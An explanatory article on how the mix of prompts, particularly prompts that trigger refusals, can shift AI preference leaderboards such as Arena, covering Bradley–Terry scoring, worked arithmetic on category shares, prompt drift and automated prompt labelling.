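# Detecting prompt categories that distort aggregate AI preference rankings

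## What a preference ranking measures and how prompts can distort it

A preference ranking orders AI models by people's votes. A visitor to a website types a request (a prompt), reads answers from two language models without knowing which wrote each one, and picks the better answer. The operator uses a large number of these votes to calculate a score for each model, then publishes the models in order of score. The best-known site of this kind opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. In mid-2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes. AI developers cite it widely.

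A model's score in a preference ranking combines votes on very different requests, including homework, code, role-play and occasionally something a model refuses to help with. Voters probably reward the more helpful answer on most of these, but on some they may be responding to another property of the models, such as how readily the models refuse. The share of such prompts in the traffic can then help decide which model ranks first. Working out whether this happens, for which prompts and by how much, takes a fair amount of statistics, much of it from educational testing.

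### From a prompt to a vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site that asks visitors to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, because thousands of strangers will not agree on what a seven out of ten means. Visitors write all the prompts themselves and can continue the conversation until they have a preference. If they still have none, they can choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the names of the two models after the vote and sends the next prompt to a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor cast it before the names appeared. Votes from a separate mode, in which visitors choose the two models themselves, do not count toward the public ranking.

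Arena also removes some votes, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* says it tightened two of the filters that do this in July 2025. One limits the number of votes kept on the most repeated prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. The other drops conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity, fewer than 4% of the total. Both filters are sensible, but they change the prompt mix, meaning the share of votes that comes from each kind of prompt. So even apart from refusals, the mix behind the leaderboard depends on both what visitors ask and which votes Arena removes.

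Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a new model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the ranking, and it usually has many more by then.

### From votes to strengths

To turn votes into scores Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each AI model i gets a number s_i, its strength, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

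P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The difference s_i − s_j is the log-odds that model i wins, which is the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Predictions depend only on these differences, so adding 5 to every model's strength would not change them. Analysts therefore fix the scale by setting one model's strength, or the average, to zero.

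The fitting is a logistic regression, which finds the model strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Because the site shows some pairs of models far more often than others, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's frequency, so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate. This weighting corrects for how often each pair appears, but not for what people ask the models.

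Published scores are in Elo points, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 Elo points. (Arena describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. The multiplier is right for strengths in base-10 logarithms, and the added constant doesn't change the gaps between scores.) On Arena's text leaderboard of 18 November 2026, the first model scored 1526 and the tenth scored 1497. That 29-point gap is 0.167 in log-odds, or odds of 1.18 to 1, so the first model would beat the tenth about 54% of the time.

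Gaps that small make a model's exact rank uncertain, so Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, calculated from the confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The tenth-placed model's spread ran from 4th to 21st.

The Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. When Arena adopted it, the site counted each tie as half a win and half a loss for each side, which was the simplest fix but a crude one. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes two older alternatives that give a tie its own probability. In the Rao–Kupper version, voters cannot tell two models apart when the difference between them falls below some threshold. Davidson's version uses a different formula to reach a similar result. In both, a tie becomes more likely as the two models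 get closer in strength. Neither version fits Arena's ties well with one tie setting for all pairs. Ameli and colleagues found errors above 10%, and the fit was much better when they let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair. The handling of ties matters more for refusals than for most prompts, because voters have little to choose between when both models decline.

### Why the scores are no longer Elo ratings

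The unit comes from Elo ratings, and so did the original method. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, published its first table in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post, with the open model Vicuna-13B on top at 1169. Under online Elo, a model's rating changes after every single vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result comes from the curve above, and K sets the step size.

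Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. If two models both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins once, the model that wins second finishes about three points ahead. The first win moves the ratings to 1016 and 984, and the second earns about 17.5 points because the lower-rated model won. A Bradley–Terry fit uses both votes together and rates the models equally. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), an explainer on the two methods, reproduces a demonstration on real Arena votes in which processing them in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. Boubdir and colleagues found, in *Elo Uncovered* (2023), that Elo scores for language models stabilize only when averaged over 100 or more reorderings.

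Elo gives recent results more weight, which makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, but not for a language model with frozen weights. LMSYS had been working around this by shuffling the votes 1,000 times. In December 2023, it announced a move to Bradley–Terry in another post titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023). A copy of LMArena's FAQ from January 2026 still described the scores as incrementally updated Elo.

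If visitors suddenly start asking for something new, an online score adjusts to the new prompts within a few thousand votes, while a score fitted to the whole history changes slowly because the old votes still count.

### One number for every kind of prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the prompt. Using it means assuming that a single score per model explains votes on every kind of request. If model A beats model B 56% of the time on poetry, it should also beat B 56% of the time on tax law and on requests for lock-picking advice.

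A single overall ranking does not show how models compare on every kind of prompt. Arena publishes separate rankings for a number of categories, which would be redundant if it did. Boubdir and colleagues also found that when model A beats B and B beats C, A does not always beat C, though they saw this mostly among models of similar strength, where chance alone will produce some such cycles.

Chiang and colleagues explain what happens when the assumption fails. The estimates still settle on a definite value as votes accumulate, and the confidence intervals remain valid with the right standard errors. But that value is the best single-number summary of the population of votes, which depends on the prompts people happened to send. If the prompts change, the correct value changes too. A narrow confidence interval means that another batch of votes from the same traffic would give about the same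 score. It doesn't mean that different traffic would, even if ten times as many votes were collected.

The formula can include extra terms to correct for known influences that have nothing to do with a model's quality. LMArena's ranking code, made public in *Arena-Rank*, has an extension for features of the context, which the site uses to adjust for the style of answers. In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections. One removes an advantage for the answer on the left of the screen, and the other removes an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Refusals are harder to correct for in this way, because refusing is part of the model's own behavior.

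### Two ideas from school testing

Designers of school tests have dealt with a similar problem for decades. For example, a mathematics test might ask, "A grocer has a gross of eggs and sells five dozen. How many are left?" The arithmetic is easy (144 − 60 = 84), but a pupil who doesn't know that a gross is 144 cannot start.

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that explain each answer on a test by a trait of the pupil and properties of the question. A question's *difficulty* is the level of ability at which a pupil has an even chance of getting it right. Its *discrimination* is how steeply that chance rises with ability. The simplest versions use a single trait, here mathematical ability. The egg question doesn't fit such a model, because two equally good mathematicians can have very different chances of getting it right. An analyst would notice that success on the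 egg question correlates more strongly with success on other wordy questions than mathematical ability can explain, and would then add a second trait, vocabulary. For a leaderboard, AI models take the place of pupils and prompts take the place of questions. General helpfulness corresponds to mathematical ability, and readiness to answer touchy requests might correspond to vocabulary. The analogy is imperfect because pupils sit a test alone, while a vote always compares two models.

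Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis tests whether a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Newcomers to the country may get the egg question right less often than pupils who grew up with the language because they are weaker at mathematics on average. The tester therefore compares only pupils with the same overall ability estimate, called the matching score. If newcomers still do worse on the egg question than natives with equal scores, the question shows DIF. To run the same check on a leaderboard, an analyst takes models that are equally strong on ordinary prompts, divides them into those that refuse often and those that seldom do, and compares how the two groups fare on sensitive prompts. The analyst has to name the groups in advance for a DIF test, whereas a second trait can emerge from the pattern of answers without anyone having suspected it.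 Neither method can settle whether the egg question is unfair, because knowing what a gross is may be part of the job if the test selects apprentices for a wholesale market.

### Three meanings of "distortion"

People who say a kind of prompt distorts a leaderboard can mean different things. Suppose model A leads model B by 40 Elo points on ordinary prompts, which gives A a 56% chance of beating B.

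Prompt categories can stretch or shrink the gap between two models without changing which one is ahead. On trivial prompts, both models answer well, voters choose almost at random, and model A's lead falls to 10 points, while on hard prompts it grows to 80. In item response theory (IRT) terms, these categories differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate the models. Arena uses this effect deliberately in its "expert" category of hard, specific prompts, which made up 5.5% of prompts when it launched in November 2025. If all models face the same opponents on the same mix of prompts, stretching and shrinking cannot reverse two models in the true ranking, but shrinking can leave them so close that noise reverses them in the measured ranking.

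Arena's handling of ties is a real example of the same effect, although no prompt category is involved. A tie counts as half a win for each model, which pulls every result toward 50% and narrows the gaps between scores. On 18 November 2026, the first model was 245 points above the 307th. In Arena's version of the table without ties, the gap between the same two places was 350 points. Removing ties cut the top models' votes by about a quarter but did not change the first eight places.

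Some prompts lead voters to judge the models on a second trait, different from the one that decides the rest of the votes. For example, on prompts that model A declines and model B answers, B may lead by 60 points even though A is stronger everywhere else. A change in the size of the gap between the models can't explain this, because it wouldn't reverse their order.

**A mismatched prompt mix** can distort a ranking through the number of votes in each category, even if the votes themselves are good evidence. The target mix is the share each category should have, given what the publisher wants the ranking for. The actual mix may differ. Arena's mix shifted substantially in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into blind battles. Arena says these conversations skew toward longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following.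 They also contain no ties, which by the arithmetic above should widen the gaps slightly. Whether the new mix is closer to the target depends on the target, which Arena has not published as a list of shares.

Arena's operators have previously suspected that a change in the mix of prompts affected scores. When LMSYS split its GPT-4 votes by version in December 2023, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. One explanation it listed was that visitors had begun sending different prompts around July, when the March version was no longer on the site. LMSYS brought the March version back and collected about 1,000 new votes, and the model still did well. This is evidence against the prompt mix as the explanation for the 49-point gap, though 1,000 votes are too few to rule it out.

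The three problems interact. A mismatch in the mix is harmless if every category yields the same strengths, and a second trait that affects one vote in a million will not change the ranking. The problems are still worth distinguishing because an analyst who mistakes one for another will apply the wrong fix. For example, reweighting the categories can fix a mismatch, but it cannot make votes on refusals measure helpfulness.

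### Distorted compared with what?

Whether these complaints matter depends on what the ranking is used for. Someone who wants to predict which answer a typical Arena visitor will prefer on a typical Arena prompt has no reason to complain, because the pooled ranking (the one that uses all votes at once) estimates almost exactly that, apart from the filters and adjustments. A school that wants a homework helper cares about a different mix of prompts. So does a bank, which may also regard a polite refusal as the correct answer to some requests and want the ranking to credit it.

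Arena describes its purpose broadly. Chiang and colleagues wrote that visitors' prompts accurately reflect real-world applications, and the current FAQ also speaks of real-world performance. But the visitors are people who chose to use a site for comparing chatbots. Up to January 2024, 77% of their conversations were in English, and the average one lasted 1.3 turns. Some visitors will be testing what a chatbot refuses to do, and such people may be more common there than among office workers drafting emails. That is a guess, but so is the claim that the leaderboard reflects ordinary use. To support a claim of distortion, a critic needs to specify what the ranking should measure and on which mix of prompts, then show how the actual ranking differs.

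### Why refusals are the leading suspect

Votes on many categories of prompt, such as humour or requests for flattery, could reflect a second trait besides general quality. Refusals are the first category to suspect because developers largely decide how readily their models refuse, and they decide differently. A model can be excellent at everything and still refuse more often than its rivals. Arena makes this problem worse because the person who wrote the prompt is also the voter, so refusals are always judged by the person refused, while third parties they may have protected have no vote.

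In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons and separated refusals on ethical grounds from those in which a model lacked the ability or the information. Pasch found a significant penalty for the ethical refusals. This is direct evidence that refusing on ethical grounds loses votes, but it does not by itself establish that the ranking is distorted. A penalty that falls on all models equally often would cancel out, and one that applies to very few prompts would have a negligible effect on the total.

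A content filter flagged 3% of requests in the Arena data up to January 2024. This is only a rough estimate of the share of prompts that trigger refusals, since models answer many flagged requests and decline many unflagged ones. Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes can be enough to change the model in first place. They deliberately chose the most influential votes, so this doesn't mean that removing any random 3% would reorder the table. Still, with ten models within 29 points of each other, a category of a few percent might decide first place or make no visible difference, depending on how differently the leading models perform on it.

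## Calculating how far the prompt mix can move a ranking

Arithmetic is mostly enough to determine whether a few percent of the votes can decide first place. The calculation requires each prompt category's share of the votes and the models' results against each other in that category.

### Two models and one awkward category

Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes on ordinary prompts. On refusal-triggering prompts (those that at least some models decline to answer) A usually declines, B usually answers, and A wins only 20%. These figures are invented, and they leave out ties. If refusal-triggering prompts make up a share w of the votes, A's overall win rate is

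0.55 × (1 − w) + 0.20 × w = 0.55 − 0.35w

With two models, the Bradley–Terry fit reproduces this win rate, and the lead in Elo points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. At w = 0 the odds are 55 to 45, which gives A a lead of 35 points. The last column of the table shows a different way of combining the categories, explained below.

| Share of refusal-triggering prompts | A's pooled win rate | A's lead, pooled votes | A's lead, averaged strengths |
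|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | +35 | +35 |
| 5% | 53.3% | +23 | +21 |
| 10% | 51.5% | +10 | +7 |
| 13% | 50.5% | +3 | −1 |
| 20% | 48.0% | −14 | −20 |

Only the prompt mix differs between rows; the models and the voters' tastes are the same. Each extra percentage point of refusal-triggering prompts lowers A's rating by about 2.4 Elo points, and A loses the lead when 0.55 − 0.35w falls to 0.5, at w = 0.05/0.35, or 14.3%.

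The crossing share depends heavily on A's lead on ordinary prompts. A's win rate is 5 percentage points above 50% on ordinary prompts and 30 points below 50% on refusal-triggering prompts, so the crossing share is 5/(5 + 30), or about 14%. If A won 52% of ordinary votes instead of 55%, the crossing share would be 2/32, or about 6%. If A won 60%, B would not catch up until refusal-triggering prompts made up a quarter of all votes.

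### Averaging votes or averaging strengths

Averaging A's leads from separate category rankings, weighted by each category's share of prompts, can put a different model first than a pooled fit to the same votes. A leads B by 35 points on ordinary prompts and trails by 241 on refusal-triggering ones. A's weighted average lead reaches zero when refusal-triggering prompts make up 12.6% of the mix, while its lead in the pooled fit lasts until 14.3%. Between those shares, the two methods disagree about which model is first. At 13%, for example, A is 3 points ahead in the pooled fit but 1 point behind in the weighted average.

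This happens because log-odds are not a linear function of win rates. Suppose 130 of 1,000 votes are on refusal-triggering prompts. If A wins 55% of the 870 ordinary votes and 20% of the other 130, it has 504.5 expected wins, a slim majority. Averaging strengths instead uses the log-odds scale, which stretches as win rates approach 0% or 100%. A's win rate is 30 points below 50% on refusal-triggering prompts and 5 points above it on ordinary ones, so the shortfall is 6 times the advantage. In log-odds it is 6.9 times as large, so the refusal-triggering prompts have more effect on the average.

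That difference is small because a 20% win rate is not very extreme. If A won only 1% of votes on refusal-triggering prompts, the pooled crossing would be at 9.3% and the averaged one at 4.2%. If A won none, its fitted strength in that category would be minus infinity, so averaging would put A last however rare those prompts were, while the pooled fit would keep A ahead as long as they made up less than 9.1% of the mix.

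Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, had to choose between these methods. They trained a language model to read a prompt and predict every AI model's strength on it, and they needed a way to combine those predictions into a ranking for a whole set of prompts. Their main method has three steps:

1. Use the strengths to calculate each pair's win rate on each prompt.
2. Average those win rates over the desired mix.
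3. Fit a single Bradley–Terry model to the averages.

If the strengths for each prompt are right, this gives exactly the scores that unlimited votes from that mix would give. The same steps work with a handful of categories in place of individual prompts, so an analyst can calculate the leaderboard under any mix without collecting new votes.

Frick and colleagues also considered averaging the strengths directly. One of their objections is that a model can gain averaged strength without becoming more likely to win on average. Model B at a share of 13%, for example, has the higher averaged strength but loses most of its votes. Someone who thinks a lopsided defeat on a few prompts should count for more than the votes lost there might still prefer averaged strengths. But they measure something different from a pooled leaderboard, so when two models are close, a critic who compares the published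 ranking with averaged category strengths may be seeing a difference between formulas rather than between prompts.

### How big a category has to be

The example follows a general rule. A's pooled win rate equals its win rate on all other prompts, plus the category's share times the difference between A's win rate in the category and its win rate elsewhere:

pooled rate = rate elsewhere + w × (rate in category − rate elsewhere)

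A category's influence on the ranking is its share of the prompts multiplied by how far the gaps between models in that category differ from the gaps in the rest. Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate equals about 7 Elo points. At a 10% share, the refusals in the example move A's win rate by 10% of 35 percentage points, which is 3.5 percentage points, or about 24 Elo points.

Since a category's influence is its share of the prompts multiplied by its difference in win rate, a large category with a modest difference can matter as much as a small one with a huge difference. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts in a public release of 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found that about 30% concerned programming and software development. If a model's win rate on those prompts were 5 percentage points below its rate on the rest, including them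 would lower its pooled rate by 1.5 points, or roughly 10 Elo points. Refusals with a 35-point difference would have the same effect if they made up 4.3% of the prompts. Refusals may well produce more dramatic reversals without being the category that most influences the ranking.

Broadening a category to include ordinary prompts doesn't increase its influence. Suppose the refusal-triggering prompts in the example, which make up 10% of the total, were combined with an equal number of prompts that both models answer normally to form a 20% "sensitive" category. A's win rate in the category would rise from 20% to 37.5%. The share would double and the difference would halve, so their product would stay at 3.5 percentage points. A category that looks harmless because its average gap is small may therefore contain a small group of prompts with a very large gap.

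The rule also helps in judging complaints about odd prompts. Jung and colleagues counted more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters still picked a winner 79% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of arbitrary choices. If those votes were coin flips, they would lower a 55% win rate to about 54.96%, a drop of a quarter of an Elo point. The researchers also found 205 versions of the question about how many r's are in "strawberry" and warned that such repetition can distort rankings. At 0.15% of votes, these prompts could shift the gap between two models by at most about one Elo point. Arena caps repeated prompts to keep that share small. Frick and colleagues note that requests for help with SQL, a database language, are only 0.6% of submissions, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to which model is best at SQL.

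A category's size limits how far it can move a ranking. The next table shows the largest lead on all other prompts that a category of each size could erase if the leader won 20% or none of the category's votes.

| Category's share of votes | Leader wins 20% there | Leader wins none there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 1% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3% | 6 points | 11 points |
| 5% | 11 points | 18 points |
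| 10% | 23 points | 39 points |

The last column is −400 × log10(1 − 2w). Both columns describe votes between two models. On a leaderboard with many models, the maximum shift is about twice as large or somewhat more, because one model could lose to every opponent on these prompts while its rival beat every opponent.

A content filter flagged 3% of requests in early Arena data. If refusal-triggering prompts were about that common, they could plausibly reverse the order of two models 5 points apart. They could account for the 29 points between first and tenth place in November 2026 only if nearly every vote in the category went the same way, which is hard to believe.

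But many models are much closer than 29 points. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues noted in March 2026 that Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of 56 Elo points, or an average of about 3 points for each of the 19 steps between them. At the example's win rate on refusals, a category with a 1.4% share would be enough to swap two models 3 points apart. Such small margins also explain how Huang and colleagues could change the top model by deleting so few votes. But a 3-point gap is usually well inside the confidence intervals, so readers already had no good reason to trust the order of those two models.

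The prompt mix hardly affects a ranking when the gaps between models' scores are wide. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on how well they build interactive data dashboards, using 3,325 votes from an automated judge. Giving every topic equal weight swapped only two models, whose scores already overlapped. Removing any single topic changed the order of at most two of the 28 model pairs.

### More than two models

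On a real leaderboard, A and B seldom meet, and the gap between them depends mostly on how each does against everybody else. The fit follows a simple condition, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits to the statistician Stephen Fienberg: the strengths must make each model's expected number of wins equal its observed number. For model i, with n_ij votes against each opponent j,

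observed wins of i = sum over j of n_ij / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The left side is only a total, so for a given number of votes per pair, a win on a poem has the same effect on the scores as a win on a request for lock-picking advice.

If every pair of models meets equally often, ranking by strength gives the same order as ranking by total wins. The stronger of two models has a higher expected win rate against every common opponent and is expected to win more than half its votes against the other, so its expected total is higher. Arena weights votes by the inverse of each pair's frequency, which moves its fit toward this balanced case. If every pair is also compared on the same prompt mix, the general rule still applies, with each model's average win rate against the whole field replacing its win rate against one rival.

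The calculation goes wrong when different pairs of models are compared on different prompts. This example adds a model C that is a copy of B, with the same win rates against A and an even record against B. Each of the three pairs gets 1,000 votes. In every row below, 300 of the 3,000 votes (10%) are on refusal-triggering prompts, and the rows differ only in which pairs receive those prompts.

| Pairs that get the 300 refusal-triggering prompts | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins | Fitted ranking |
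|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs, 100 each | 1,030 | 985 | 985 | A leads B and C by 10 points |
| Only B against C | 1,100 | 950 | 950 | A leads B and C by 35 points |
| A against B and A against C, 150 each | 995 | 1,002.5 | 1,002.5 | B and C lead A by 2 points |
| Only A against C | 995 | 950 | 1,055 | C leads A by 14 points and B by 24 |

In the last row, two identical models end up 24 points apart, with the refusing model between them, because C faced A more often on prompts that A declines. The overall share of these prompts is 10% in all four cases, so an analyst has to check the share for each pair of models to detect the problem.

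Arena picks its pairs at random, so models on the site at the same time should see about the same prompts. Models on the site at different times may not. The last row shows what would happen if B left before people began sending refusal-triggering prompts, while A and C stayed and continued to be paired with each other. Old and new models on a long-running leaderboard are in roughly that position, although how much their prompts differ would have to be measured.

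*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether log-odds add up along chains of models, as they must if one score per model is enough. In log-odds, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C should equal A's lead over C. This did not hold for closely related models in 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their votes, excluding ties, whereas their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. On the whole, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied for pairs of versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one model generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company.

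An uneven prompt mix could have produced this pattern if related models happened to be compared on unusual prompts. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues reweighted each pair's votes to match the mix for unrelated models. The three figures were almost unchanged, at 1.37, 1.25 and 1.13. Giving every model a separate score for each week, which removes much of the effect of slow changes in the traffic, also made little difference. So uneven prompts do not explain why related models' results depart from their scores. The test covers only prompt differences the researchers could measure, and it was not designed to compare refusing models with the rest.

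### How Arena's prompts have drifted

The traffic has changed. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations in July 2025, reported that English accounted for slightly more than half of the traffic, down from 77% in the early data. Hard prompts made up 37% of recent votes, coding 26%, instruction following 21%, creative writing 12% and mathematics 7%. These categories overlap, and none is for refusals.

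Compared with the period before 17 April 2025, the shares of hard prompts and coding had risen substantially, while instruction following, mathematics and creative writing had fallen. Some of the change came from how prompts were labelled rather than what people asked. LMArena had replaced the language model that labels prompts, and it attributes most of the drop in instruction following to the new labeller being stricter.

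LMArena's accuracy figures show how large such an effect can be. The old labeller caught 88.6% of true instruction-following prompts, but only 56.6% of its labels were right, so it applied about 157 labels for every 100 true cases (88.6 / 56.6). The new labeller caught 69.8%, and 88.6% of its labels were right, which gives 79 labels per 100 true cases. If the test set resembles the real traffic, changing the labeller would by itself halve the measured share of instruction-following prompts.

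The same calculation for hard prompts gives an increase of about a fifth with no change in the traffic. Some of the reported rise in hard prompts may therefore also come from the labeller, though LMArena doesn't mention this. The fall in creative writing seems more likely to be real, since both labellers would report nearly the same share for the same traffic.

LMArena also plotted the models' scores over time, and they changed, but it is difficult to say how much of that change came from the prompts. To make different dates comparable, LMArena fixed the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measured the others relative to it. This works if Mixtral's standing relative to the others stays the same. If prompts become harder and Mixtral handles hard prompts badly, every stronger model's score will rise even if none of them has improved. The gap between two current models is safer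 to compare across dates than their scores, though the prompt mix can change that gap too.

The clearest effect in the July 2025 data comes from conversations that continued after a vote. A redesign of the site made this possible, with two new models taking over and both receiving the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and a few others, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and noticeably raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. A Gemini model's score fell less when the answer it was given had also come from a Gemini model.

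### What Arena changed in May 2026

Arena made a bigger change of this sort the following year. In March 2026 it began converting 10% of its one-model chat sessions, which it calls direct chats, into battles between two randomly chosen models, and on 12 May it started counting votes from these battles toward the leaderboards. It said it would add the votes collected since March over the following month, and warned that scores might "shift slightly".

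The converted chats include earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding. Arena did not report the shares of these types of prompts or how many of its votes now come from direct chats. The 10% is a share of direct-chat sessions, so it is little help in estimating the share of votes.

Arena corrected the new votes for two biases, toward the left-hand answer and toward models from the same company as the earlier turns, by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry fit in its text, vision, search and document rankings. (The same-company bias looks like a general form of what LMArena had noticed with Gemini a year before.) Arena named the two terms without publishing the full formula, but the natural way to write it is

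log-odds that left beats right = s_left − s_right + b × D + c × (O_left − O_right)

D is 1 for a vote from a converted chat and 0 otherwise. O is 1 for a model from the same company as the earlier turns and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates b and c together with the models' strengths. If b were 0.1, the left-hand answer would win 52.5% of converted chats between equally strong models, and the extra 2.5 points would count as an effect of position rather than of model strength.

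These two terms adjust for where an answer appeared and who wrote the earlier turns. They don't adjust for the shift toward longer and harder prompts, so that shift still affects the scores. Arena may want this, since people in direct chat came to use a model rather than compare two, and their prompts could be closer to everyday use.

Counting votes from direct chats could raise or lower the share of prompts that trigger refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of prompts in ordinary battles trigger refusals but only 2% in direct chats do, because fewer people there are testing the limits. If half of all votes came from direct chats, the overall share would drop to 6%, and model A's lead over model B would grow from 10 Elo points to 20. If people test the limits more in direct chats, A's lead would shrink instead. Arena has not published the figures needed to tell which is the case.

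The new votes also recreate the problem of the two identical models. Models that left the site before March 2026 have no votes from converted chats, while models that stayed keep collecting them. A gap between an old model and a current one now partly reflects the difference in their prompts.

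## Sorting prompts into categories and identifying refusals

An analyst has to decide which votes belong to a category before calculating its share or win rates. Arena has millions of prompts, too many for people to read, so software does most of the sorting. The results depend on the definition the software applies and on its sorting errors.

### How Arena builds a category

In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, Li, Chiang and colleagues describe using a language model to check every prompt against a category's checklist. The creative writing checklist asks whether a prompt calls for originality, artistic or emotional expression, or writing that goes beyond reporting facts. A request for a humorously sarcastic thank-you email passes, but a request for just a thank-you email does not. Simpler rules are enough for some categories, such as language or length. Each category's ranking is an ordinary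 fit to the votes with that label. A conversation can have several labels or none, as LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains.

Before using a labeller on the whole dataset, the team tests it on a sample of 2,000 to 5,000 votes. The "correct" answers in this test come mainly from stronger language models, with some manual checking. When LMArena compared labellers in 2025, for example, it counted a prompt as belonging to a category if at least two of four large models assigned it there. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with stronger models, which may make the same errors as the labeller.

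A labeller can also be accurate overall and still be wrong about many of the prompts it puts in a category. The first creative-writing labeller was 96.1% accurate and caught 96.6% of the creative prompts, but only 66.7% of the prompts it labelled creative were creative. This is possible because creative prompts are uncommon. The three figures imply that they made up about 7.5% of the sample, while the labeller marked about 11% as creative. If the sample was typical, a third of the votes behind the creative-writing ranking were on other kinds of prompt.

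A prompt counts as "hard" if it meets at least six of seven criteria, which include specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) used Llama 3 70B to check more than a million prompts, and about 20% qualified. "Hello" met none of the criteria, while a request for a precise recipe for hydroponic lettuce nutrients met six. By mid-2025, the share of hard prompts had reached 37%. The change of labeller described earlier would only have raised it to about 24%, so visitors were probably asking harder questions.

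For its newer "expert" category, LMArena used the language model DeepSeek V3 to judge from the prompt alone whether the question reflected an expert's reasoning. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, 5.5% of all prompts are expert and 3.8% are both expert and "hard", so nearly a third of expert prompts are not hard. One example is a question about communication failures in a railway incident. A question about getting rid of algae in an aquarium is hard but not expert.

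LMArena also sorts prompts into 23 occupational fields, adapted from a US government job classification. The largest are software and IT (about 28% of prompts), writing and language (25%) and the sciences (17%). LMArena expects these automated labels to be noisier than labels from human experts.

Category definitions also change. On 16 October 2025, Arena tightened its coding rule to exclude text that merely looked like code, such as text formatted with markdown, and applied the new rule to past votes as well. This made the coding category smaller, so a model's coding score could change without any new votes. Arena has since released the history of its published leaderboards, and anyone using it to track progress in coding should check for a jump around that date. Applying the rule to old votes makes the current table consistent, but analysts still need to record when the labels were made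 as well as when people voted.

### Categories learned from the votes

Grouping prompts by subject can miss differences that matter for a ranking. One mathematics prompt may need only a remembered fact, while another needs a long proof and has more in common with a logic puzzle. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, let the models' results help decide which prompts belong together. Each of their clusters has its own set of Bradley–Terry strengths and a typical meaning, represented by a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Starting from random assignments, the algorithm repeats two steps:

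1. Refit each cluster's strengths and typical meaning to the prompts assigned to it.
2. Move each prompt toward the clusters whose strengths best predict the results on that prompt and whose typical meaning is closest to it.

A prompt can belong partly to several clusters.

Wu and colleagues tested this on benchmark questions with automatically scored answers, which they converted into comparisons between models. On their measure of how well the strengths predict new comparisons, the learned clusters beat human subject labels by an average of 17.6 percentage points and clusters based only on meaning by 18.0. But this advantage depends heavily on a "probe", one comparison on the new prompt that the method is given before it predicts the rest. Without the probe, the average lead over meaning-only clusters was about 1 point.

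Arena's votes don't suit this method well. Wu and colleagues normally clustered prompts using seven comparisons per prompt, but in a public version of Frick and colleagues' data, which has 128,287 votes, different pairs of models almost never answered the same prompt. Using a prompt's only vote as the probe would leave no other vote to predict. An algorithm that groups prompts by unusual model results will also find some groups that are unusual only by chance, so an analyst would have to form the clusters on one set of votes and test them on another.

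Learned clusters could still reveal a category that nobody had suspected. But refusals are already suspected of distorting rankings, and a definition written in advance is easier to check than a learned cluster.

### Labelling the prompt or the response

A refusal label can describe the prompt (models tend to decline it) or the response (this model declined it). Response labels are easier to produce because the responses are already in the data. But they are a bad way to choose which votes to include in a ranking, because refusing is part of the behaviour the ranking compares.

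Arena's "Exclude Refusal" option, described in *Chatbot Arena Categories*, dropped every vote in which at least one model refused. Arena labeled responses as refusals by searching them for phrases such as "I can't assist".

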